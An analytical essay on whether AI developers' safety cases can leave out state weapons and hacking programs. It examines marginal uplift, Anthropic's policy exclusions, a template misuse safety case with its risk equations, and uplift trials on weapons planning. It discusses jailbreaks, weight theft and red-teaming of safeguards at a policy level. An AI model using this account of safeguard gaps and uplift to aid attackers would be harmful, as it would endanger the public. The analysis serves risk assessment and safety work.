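# How much one frontier AI model adds to state programs that have other options

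## What is the argument for leaving state attackers out?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train these models and sell access to them over the internet. A model that can help a chemist plan a synthesis or a programmer find a flaw in code can also help someone make a poison or break into a network, so developers add safeguards to stop or detect misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests and run classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. They also check users' identities and ban accounts.

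Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. The model is a large set of trained numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it without a classifier monitoring its use or an account that the developer can close. A developer therefore has to guard against misuse of the product and, separately, against theft of the weights.

A developer can argue that a model is safe enough to release by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until they are testable.

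The stated setting of a safety case includes the attackers, who range from a lone amateur to an intelligence service with thousands of staff. Developers sort them into classes by skill and resources. An excluded attacker is a class that the safety case does not claim to withstand. State programs, meaning government-run or government-directed efforts to develop weapons or conduct hacking operations, are natural candidates for exclusion. Even if they are excluded, any harm they could do with the model remains part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards.

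Whether that remainder matters depends on uplift, the increase in an actor's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI model. Uplift is measured against a baseline, the situation without the model. The baseline might be a search engine and some textbooks for a student with no laboratory experience, while for a government laboratory it is a staff of specialists, a budget, and whatever other AI models it can use. Marginal uplift is what one particular model adds to everything else available to the actor. The argument for leaving states out is that their marginal uplift is small.

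### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A state program has other options. It employs experts. It may have a domestic model, built by a company or institute in its own country. It can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to run and alter. Or it can steal the weights of a frontier model.
2. With these options the program can already do nearly everything that it could do with the frontier model in question.
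3. So the marginal uplift from that one model is small.
4. A safety case has to show only that the model adds no more than a stated amount of risk.
5. So the safety case may exclude state programs and still support its conclusion.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a state program's other options are equivalent to the model. A program that employs virologists may still lack what a model offers, such as speed or knowledge of a neighboring field. Theft is also an odd item on the list of options, because the program might steal the very model whose uplift is in dispute. Risk also depends on how much harm an actor can do, not only on how much more able it becomes. A small gain for a program that can already kill many people could add more risk than a large gain for an amateur who will probably fail anyway.

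The marginal uplift could be small because the model is too weak to tell experts anything they don't know, or because it can help them but is no stronger than something else they can get. Tests of the model alone can support the first explanation, but supporting the second would also require testing the substitutes.

### The exclusion in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic wrote a version of this argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that ties stronger protections to more dangerous abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) groups the protections into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. Each level has a deployment standard, against misuse of the product, and a security standard, against theft of the weights. ASL-3 applies when the company cannot rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate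 science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3, its Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it did so as a precaution, before establishing whether the model needed that level.

Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic aims to protect the model's weights from hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, its own employees (with limits), and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for instance through a new chain of exploits or by turning an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and skill. Anthropic's stated reason is that further testing "should confirm that the model would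 not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

This is a prediction, and the policy requires Anthropic to test it. When Anthropic upgrades a model to ASL-3, it must also run a follow-up capability assessment to check that the model falls well short of the thresholds at which ASL-3 would no longer be enough. One of those thresholds, added in version 2.1 of March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programs. The assessors have to map the likely routes to harm and test the model on the relevant tasks. They must assume that jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and weight theft can happen, so they test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability. They also forecast how much results will improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough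 below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it. Anthropic reported that it had determined that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

So the company reported that the test result for one model matched the prediction. But the prediction concerns the ability to do harm in general, while the thresholds in version 2.2 cover only the four kinds of weapons above and the automation of AI research. Under that version, Anthropic would keep assessing hacking capability but had no threshold for it, so there was no set standard for judging how much a state hacking operation would gain. The result also applies to only one model, and a more capable successor needs its own assessment.

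The test also doesn't support the part of the argument about substitutes. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the companion deployment standard, counts harm relative to a world in which attackers had only the sorts of tools available in 2023. On that baseline, an open-weight model published in 2025 doesn't reduce the uplift from Claude. But one criterion in the policy itself compares the model being assessed with "other available tools", which might well include that open-weight model. A state program could therefore have a large uplift on the 2023 baseline and almost none on the policy's.

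The exclusion also applies only to the theft of model weights. Anthropic does not claim there that states gain little from using Claude as ordinary customers, through a front company or false accounts. The deployment standard has no matching list of excluded states. Its analysis does concentrate on non-experts who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it gives little attention to experts in a government laboratory, but that follows from the threshold that ASL-3 addresses and not from any finding about states. In the activation report, Anthropic describes the excluded group more loosely than in the policy, as nation-state attackers and advanced persistent threats (well-resourced groups that break into a network and stay there). A reader who saw only that sentence could mistake it for a judgement on states in general.

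### What later versions say

Version 2.2 widened the exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, with or without state backing. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the reasons, which do not include a claim that states would gain little. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft, and only a few employees could steal the weights in any case. The scenarios about automated AI research mostly did not depend on theft.

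Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reasoning is that total risk depends on every developer, and that if the careful ones paused, the least careful might set the pace. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026 and the latest available, keeps that structure. For each threshold, it recommends which attackers a developer's argument should cover, but it has no list of excluded attackers.

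| What the model can do | Attackers the developer's argument should cover | What Anthropic plans on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individual users and relatively small teams | Keep ASL-3 protections or better |
| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Threat actors generally, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection |
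| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, with AI research as the test case | Any user or team of users, including those with the backing of top-tier states | Among other measures, research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers |

In version 2.2, Anthropic left out the most capable states because they would gain little from the model. In version 3.4, it accepts that they would gain a good deal once models are capable enough. For models that can automate research, it recommends a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether the team used the product or stole the weights. This is consistent with the earlier reasoning, since a model that could replace a research department would presumably add something to any state's program. But Anthropic says it cannot commit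 to the recommendations unilaterally, so it recommends more protection than it promises to provide.

Version 3.4 also describes a closely related argument, "marginal risk analysis", which holds that a developer's own systems pose relatively less risk given the risk that other AI systems pose anyway. If such an analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The company also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution looks limited. These conditions suggest that Anthropic considers the reasoning usable but open to abuse.

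On the product side, Anthropic has started to prepare for state attackers. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program, which pays people who report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives one motive as staying ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors" with large teams devoted to breaking the safeguards. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This is evidence that its testing has improved, but not yet that the classifiers would hold against a state team.

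### A safety case that counts only novices

Clymer and colleagues present a misuse safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the risk of some class of harms, X, above a threshold. The case rests on three main claims. C1, which sets the scope for the other two, is that the assistant can pose risks of class X only by helping novice actors along one particular pathway, Y. C2 is that the assistant will not push risk above the threshold along that pathway as long as the safeguards and procedures hold. C3 is that the safeguards will stay in place.

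Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A single line of the case therefore excludes funded criminal groups, trained scientists acting alone and every state program. The only evidence supporting that line is expert assessment of the results of dangerous capability evaluations, which test what the model can do in a harmful field.

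The later steps are all based on novices. The red team, whom the developer pays to try to break the safeguards, has to be more competent on average than individual novices. A misuse attempt is defined as an effort by a novice that lasts more than two weeks. The equations that turn the red team's results into an estimate of expected harm use the time that novices would be willing to spend. If C1 were false, no later step would reveal it.

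The wording of C1 varies. The version just given comes from the executive summary. In the full safety case, C1 doesn't mention novices and claims that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold only through pathway Y. This version is easier to defend because it allows for small contributions elsewhere. But it also covers state programs that work along pathway Y, and all the evidence for C2 concerns novices. A developer who adopted the outline would have to either keep the summary's broader claim and provide much more evidence for it, or use the full case's narrower claim and add a second analysis for expert users of pathway Y.

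This criticism should not be pressed too hard, because the safety case is a template that deliberately leaves X and Y blank and includes a warning that real evaluations of this kind would be highly uncertain. It does not argue that states have alternatives, and it says little about states. Still, it shows that a safety case can exclude attackers with little justification. Anthropic at least named the attackers it was leaving out, gave a reason and tied the reason to a threshold that could prove it wrong. C1 has no such threshold. It depends on experts looking at the capability results and being satisfied.

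### Three different reasons

A developer may leave state attackers out of a safety case because they would gain little from the model, because nobody can stop them, or because they are unlikely to attack. These reasons are easily confused because they all lead to the same exclusion, but each needs different evidence. Measurements of marginal uplift help assess how much states would gain, but cannot establish that they are unstoppable or unlikely to attack.

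One argument for leaving state attackers out is that they cannot be stopped. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its post on the version 3.0 rewrite, Anthropic cited the view of RAND, an American research institute, that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible". If this is right, it may be a good reason not to promise such protection, but it doesn't show that a successful attack would do little harm. If the model would also help a state program greatly, the excluded risk could be the largest in the analysis, and a developer who excludes state attackers for this reason ought to report it as residual risk, with some estimate of its size.

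The claim that states are unlikely to attack concerns their intentions and how often they would attack. In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic concentrates on the routes to a weapon that it considers most likely and accepts weaker protection against others. It also judges several further possibilities unlikely in light of its safeguards, including that a thief takes the weights and makes an unguarded version widely available. This possibility matters for the argument about states because the thief might be a state program. Even if the model added little or nothing to that program's own weapons work, other people could still use the copy for theirs. Clymer and colleagues also rely on likelihood when they support C3 by judging that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

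In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic justified the ASL-3 exclusion on the grounds that the excluded attackers would gain little, but it drew the line by hacking skill. A state program that sends out crude, untargeted attacks is in scope, and one that builds a new chain of exploits specifically for Anthropic is out. What a program could do with the weights does not depend on how it got them, so the line makes more sense as a judgement about which attackers the company could realistically stop. A government may also have excellent hackers and a poor biology program. Its hackers would then put it outside the security standard, even though its biologists stand to gain from what they steal.

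## How is marginal uplift to a state program calculated?

Judging how much a model would help a government's biologists requires converting that help into an amount of harm. Clymer and colleagues do this for novices with a short set of equations. The equations need changes before they fit a state program, but most of their structure still applies.

### The equations for novices

Uplift, in this calculation, is the risk when people can use the assistant with its safeguards on, minus the risk when nobody has deployed it:

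U = R_post − R_none

Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, averaged over the time that attackers invest:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable* is a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the work. It lists three kinds of input: tests of dangerous capabilities, analysis of likely threats, and red-teaming.

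| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number would come from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts' estimate |
| D | Expected damage from one success, in deaths, dollars or another unit | Experts' estimate |
| f(t) | How attackers are spread by the time t they will invest | Experts' estimate |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant deployed | Experts' estimate |
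| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts' estimate, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day to an assistant without safeguards | Experts' estimate, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red-team results |

The integral averages the chance of success after each length of time, weighted by the share of attackers who would go on for that long.

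The remaining curve, p_post(t), is the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant. Clymer and colleagues get it by stretching the curve for the unguarded one:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice needs answers to 30 requests and makes three a day, which would take ten days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 30 that he would otherwise have had on day 10. In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk by adding a delay during which the novice may give up.

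The published equations seem to contain a misprint. They use p_pre, the curve for the unguarded assistant, for the risk with no assistant, but the paper's list of symbols defines p_none for that risk, and its text describes the first step as estimating the risk without the assistant. The equations above therefore use p_none. The printed version could never show any uplift, because safeguards only add time. That means p_post cannot be higher than p_pre, and the difference would be zero or negative however dangerous the assistant was.

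### Changing the equations for a state

The definition of the baseline, "no AI assistant deployed", leaves open whether attackers could still use other companies' models. For a state program that is most of the question. Its baseline should be the best mix of its other options, including rival commercial models. Call its chance of success with that mix p_alt, and its chance with the same mix plus the model in question p_with. The marginal uplift, expressed as harm, is then

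added harm = a × D × (p_with − p_alt)

with both chances averaged over time as before.

The best mix of options can be better than the best single option, since a program might use a domestic model for planning and an open-weight one for code on a secret network. But even the best mix may be weak at one step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats a cyberattack as a series of steps that must all succeed, so it multiplies their chances of success. If a project has five such steps, and a program has a 0.95 chance at four of them and a 0.4 chance at the fifth, its overall chance is about 0.33. A model that matches the program's other options on four steps but raises the weak one to 0.6 brings the total to about 0.49, an increase that a comparison of average test scores could easily miss.

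Several assumptions behind the novice version also fail for a state. Clymer and colleagues assume many independent attempts, but a state may run one program for decades and learn from each failure. They also assume that an attacker benefits from only a fixed number of requests per day, but a government can assign a team to use the model. Safeguards that exhaust a novice may barely delay a paid team of jailbreakers. If the program has the model's weights, E(r) is zero.

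For a state program, damage (D) has to be an average that includes the chance that the weapon is never used. A novice who makes a weapon presumably means to use it, but a government may keep one in storage for decades. A weapon that would do damage of 100,000 if used, with a one in ten chance of use, enters the sum as 10,000.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented. Damage is in arbitrary units, and 0.1 attempts per year means one attempt every ten years.

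| Attacker | Attempts per year | Damage per success | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2 |
| Advanced state | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 10 |
| Less advanced state | 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 45 |
| Less advanced state already using open-weight models | 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 9 |

The model triples the novices' chance of success and raises the advanced state's by about one-eightieth, so the novices get far more uplift in the usual sense. But helping the state adds five times as much expected harm, because each of its successes does far more damage. A small gain in ability can therefore add a lot of risk, so showing that states gain little is not enough to justify leaving them out.

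The less advanced state adds the most because it has enough resources to make a serious attempt and enough gaps for the model to fill. It would take evidence to show whether real programs look like this, and the ranking depends heavily on the inputs. If a success by the advanced state did damage of 1,000 instead of 10,000, that state would add 1, less than the novices do.

### Which baseline to use

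The last two rows of the table describe the same state and model. Only the baseline differs, and the added harm falls from 45 to 9. If a rival company's model already brought the program to 0.35, the added harm would be zero.

Developers have mostly chosen baselines fixed at a past date, as Anthropic did with the tools of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets the lower one if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Murray, Quarks and colleagues go further and assume attackers who have either no AI or AI that could not solve even the easiest test task in the study.

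A fixed baseline has the advantage of staying the same when somebody releases a new model. But the older it gets, the more a comparison against it measures the progress of AI as a whole rather than the effect of one model.

The alternative is to compare the model with what is available now. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this for open-weight releases, because a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also reports that most current evaluations do not make the comparison systematically. So when a developer claims that states have equally good substitutes, often nobody has made the comparison needed to support that claim.

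A current baseline rises with every release, which hides the total uplift from a series of models. Suppose five models come out in turn, and each raises the less advanced state's chance by 0.03. Each adds 9 compared with the one before. Together they raise the chance from 0.20 to 0.35 and add 45, though no developer reported more than 9. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing new models only with existing ones for this reason, and calls the practice a "slippery slope," especially for open-weight models. A company can withdraw a closed model from its servers, but nobody can recall published weights, so an open-weight release raises the baseline permanently.

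A rival's closed model belongs in a state's baseline only to the extent that the state can use it for weapons work, which depends on the rival's refusals, classifiers and account bans. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) cautions against assuming that such restrictions work, since users can get around them, but a developer shouldn't assume that they fail, either.

Comparing a model with the options a state has today is the only way to test whether the state has good substitutes for it. But a developer who reports only that comparison hides how gains add up over time. It is sensible to publish both what the model adds to today's options and what the state can now do that it could not do in some fixed year.

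### What the sum leaves out

Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts constant and assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. For state programs, though, these assumptions leave out large effects on risk.

The equations leave out speed and secrecy. Suppose a program has a 0.8 chance of producing a weapon within ten years, with or without the model, but would finish three years sooner with it. If the government is willing to pay for all ten years, the equations give an uplift of zero, even though the state may hold the weapon for three extra years. Secrecy matters because a smaller team that needs fewer purchases and less outside advice gives foreign intelligence services less to notice, and so less chance to intervene.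 OpenAI studies nuclear weapons but has not yet set a formal threshold for them. Its entry on the area includes concern about a model that could significantly speed up a nuclear program while the program stays undetected.

Other effects change the number of attempts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year. Together with the chance of success and the damage, that gives four factors, all of which AI may change:

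added harm = (actors × attempts × chance × damage, with AI) − (the same product without it)

The number of operations matters most for hacking, where an agency can run many at once. If a model lets a unit carry out 40 operations a year instead of 20, with the same chance of success and the same damage each time, expected harm doubles, but the novice equations would show no change.

Lower costs often increase uplift by letting a program with a fixed budget make more attempts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe one way to measure the savings, drawn from earlier work by Rodriguez and others on AI-assisted hacking. The method is to find the steps that take at least a tenth of an attack's total resources and estimate how much cheaper AI makes them. A state with plenty of money may care little about the savings, but they could determine whether a less advanced program goes ahead with the work.

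A program that starts only because the model exists has no earlier risk to subtract, so all of its expected harm counts as uplift. In the example of the less advanced state, if the model improves the state's chances and also leads similar governments to try, raising attempts from 0.10 to 0.12 per year, added harm rises from 45 to 66. The extra attempts add 21, almost half as much as the 45 added by the improvement in ability.

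The sum can also overstate the harm, because defenders use AI too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* recommends that estimates of marginal risk account for how defenses will adapt, partly with help from the same models. If a model finds software flaws and the software's owners fix them promptly, a state's hackers may have less to attack. The prospect of better defenses is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software patch.

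Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the four factors to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They estimated that the AI available in October 2025 increased the harm from seven of them. They had picked scenarios where they expected AI to help, so this count is weak evidence of how often AI increases harm in general. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help either weaker or stronger attackers more.

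State espionage was one of the two scenarios where estimated harm fell, but this is weak evidence for leaving states out. Human experts made estimates only for ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, including espionage, the study used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder a skilled team, though they conceded that such a team could limit the problem. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. A real loss is unlikely, because a competent agency can stop using a tool that doesn't help. In the ransomware scenario, where both methods were used, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated ones did.

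### What can be measured

Researchers can test some of the inputs. A red team can time how long it takes to get past safeguards. Researchers can also run the models they can obtain on the same tasks and measure the gaps between them, or run uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues consider uplift studies and red-teaming the most comprehensive kinds of evidence, but expensive and soon out of date. They instead rely on benchmarks, which are cheaper, and ask experts what a given score would mean in practice. For example, experts might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in writing a particular piece of malware with a model's help, if a certain coding task were the hardest that the model could reliably solve.

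The answers are informed guesses, and they are least reliable for the number of attempts and the damage, which make the advanced state dangerous in the invented example. When nine security experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario, they differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than over chances of success. Part of the reason may be that quantities have no upper limit, unlike probabilities. There is also little data to correct the guesses, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet or never notice. For a secret weapons program, an outside developer may not know whether an attempt is under way, let alone how likely it is to succeed without the model.

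Anthropic concluded in its deployment report that it could not feasibly make confident numerical statements about the risk of catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons, and used a mostly qualitative standard instead. Clymer and colleagues also warn about uncertainty, but think a rough numerical model is better than none. Uncertainty also compounds when an argument depends on several guesses. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of a safety case for hacking with seven components. If the components are independent and all necessary, a developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the conclusion.

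The calculation may be more useful in reverse. A developer can set a limit on added harm, say 5 in the invented units, and divide it by attempts times damage to get the largest acceptable rise in a state's chance of success. That rise is 0.005 for the advanced state and about 0.017 for the less advanced one. The developer can then ask whether any feasible test could detect a difference that small. By the standard formula for comparing two success rates, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, telling 0.80 from 0.81 takes about 25,000 trials in each group. Telling 0.20 from 0.35 takes about 135, but if open-weight models have already raised the less advanced state to 0.32, telling 0.32 from 0.35 takes nearly 4,000. Testers could plausibly detect a large gain by a less advanced program over old tools, but they would struggle to show that a state gains almost nothing over its current alternatives.

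## Does in-house expertise make a model redundant?

A state program's most obvious alternative to a frontier model is its own staff. Trained virologists may make the model nearly worthless to a government laboratory, depending on which of two mechanisms is stronger.

In-house expertise may substitute for a model, which adds little if experts already know the information it would provide. Expertise may also complement the model. Experts ask better questions, catch errors, and have the skill and equipment to act on the answers, so they may gain more than novices.

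A trial with four groups, experts and novices each with and without the model, could compare substitution with complementarity. Substitution is stronger on a given task if the model raises novices' success rate more than experts', and complementarity is stronger if the reverse is true. But the argument for leaving states out holds only if the experts' gain is close to zero, and a model could help novices more than experts while still helping experts a great deal. Success rates also don't measure any time saved.

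### Trials with novices

Researchers have mostly measured how much models help novices rather than experts. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which the company gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

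In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The last figure is an uplift of 2.53 times, a little below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for ASL-3. Every plan still had critical failures. The ratio can't apply to experts, because someone who would score 80% unaided could improve by 1.25 times at most.

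Nobody tried to carry out those plans. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

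This is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems likely, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

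Neither trial tested an expert state team. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of the models on one task, growing cells. But they had excluded experienced people, so they were comparing novices with slightly more experienced ones. They think experts might gain more because experts can ask precise questions and recognize a bad answer, which their participants often could not do. On a DNA assembly task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents, and people with models requested the right materials no more often than people without.

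Models help novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Four of the sets also had results from experts who had only the internet, and novices with models beat the experts on three.

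That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that in-house expertise fully replaces a model. If the experts had already known what the models would say, they should have done at least as well as the novices who had models. Models working alone often did better than those novices, so an expert might have gained just by copying a model's answers. But the experts had no model, so their scores cannot show how much one would have helped them.

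### Trials with trained scientists

The most direct evidence on experts comes from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned on its own Claude Mythos models in 2026.

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure, Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | Biologists with PhDs but no weapons or defense expertise: 12 with the model, 6 with internet only | Significantly better protocols with the model, but an average of 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18 |
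| Planning a catastrophic attack, Mythos Preview (April) | 10 biologists of the same kind, all with the model | No plan that graders judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
| Expert red-teaming, Mythos Preview (April) | More than a dozen specialists, all with the model | Median uplift rating of 2 out of 4 |
| Planning an attack with a new chemical agent, Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June) | 7 chemists with PhDs and the model, 3 with internet only | Significant uplift over the internet-only group; ratings clustered at "moderate" |
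| Defending a crop against an engineered disease, Mythos 5 (June) | 6 biologists, each paired with an expert in using models: 3 plant-disease specialists, 3 generalists | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| The same crop exercise, Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September) | 5 biologists, paired in the same way: 2 specialists, 3 generalists | Specialist teams slightly ahead; graders could not reliably tell them apart |

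The specialists who tested Mythos Preview did not find it redundant. On their scale, a 2 means that the model gives specific, usable information, saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Nobody gave it a 4, which means rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. Specialists said that it could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. However, these are impressions, and no comparable group of specialists did the work without the model. Specialists' ratings also varied widely. One chemist gave Mythos 5.1 a zero, while two others rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert.

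The attack-planning tests of Mythos Preview offer some evidence that expertise and the model complement each other. Using the same model on the same kind of scenario, specialists consistently produced largely feasible plans, while ordinary PhD biologists' plans all had serious gaps. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. But the specialists might have done nearly as well without it. The tests of Mythos 5.1 are more telling, because Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

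The crop exercises suggest that a model can substitute for in-house expertise. Specialist plant pathologists would normally be expected to beat general microbiologists on a problem in their own field, but the difference nearly disappeared when every team had a model. If the specialists would have been ahead without it, the generalists gained more from it. But the specialists seem to have gained a lot too. In the June exercise, graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools, while each two-person team had 16 hours. Even if the graders overestimated by a factor of five, a specialist team would have saved more than two weeks.

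In the virology trial, the biologists seem to have added little to the model. Working alone in five runs, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, gives average scores on the full marking scheme that range from 0.27 for the internet-only group to 0.68 for the model alone. General training in biology may therefore be too little expertise to complement the model, at least on a task that depends on one specialized procedure.

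The samples are too small for fine comparisons. In the same trial, people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model was probably not worse, since each group had only ten people and the earlier group had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours. In all of these exercises, the end product was also a document. Participants lacked what a state program would have, such as a laboratory to test the model's suggestions, colleagues in other fields, and years to correct mistakes.

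### How the answer changes with the task

In-house expertise should replace a model most fully when the task is recalling facts. Specialists already know most of the standard facts of their field, so a model that supplies them saves only the time of looking them up.

Even specialists may benefit from a model when troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions with images, specialists averaged 22% on questions within their own fields and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so the specialists would presumably have done better with the model's help. In a real laboratory, however, somebody also has to notice the fault and describe it accurately before the model can help, and experience is useful for both.

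In design work, how much a model adds to in-house expertise depends largely on how open the problem is. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics tested models on a narrow problem, designing RNA sequences, that Dyno had also set for 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview's average result was better than three-quarters of theirs but did not consistently match the top tenth. A program that employs one of the world's best designers would gain little from that ability, but most programs don't employ one. The models did worse on open-ended projects. Reviewers complained that the models chose elaborate designs over simple ones that were likelier to work, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and retracted optimistic plans only when someone objected. An expert can correct these faults,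 so combining the model with in-house expertise should matter more on these projects.

The largest sample comes from coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code. The more a user knew about the subject of the task, the more work Claude did per instruction. Users made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. These findings are consistent with the model complementing expertise, although experts may also have brought tasks that were easier to delegate, and more work per instruction doesn't necessarily mean a better result. In hacking, the model may replace expertise at least as much as it complements it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes lone operators running campaigns that until recently would have needed many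 skilled people.

In-house expertise does least to make a model redundant when the work spans several fields. A weapons project needs many kinds of knowledge, and a specialist in one of them is close to a novice in most of the others. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped users most in the fields they knew least. One of them cautioned that the model may only seem more helpful there, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. In a large program, a specialist can have a colleague check the model's answer or ask the colleague instead, but in a small program the model may be the only source of advice on the project's weakest step.

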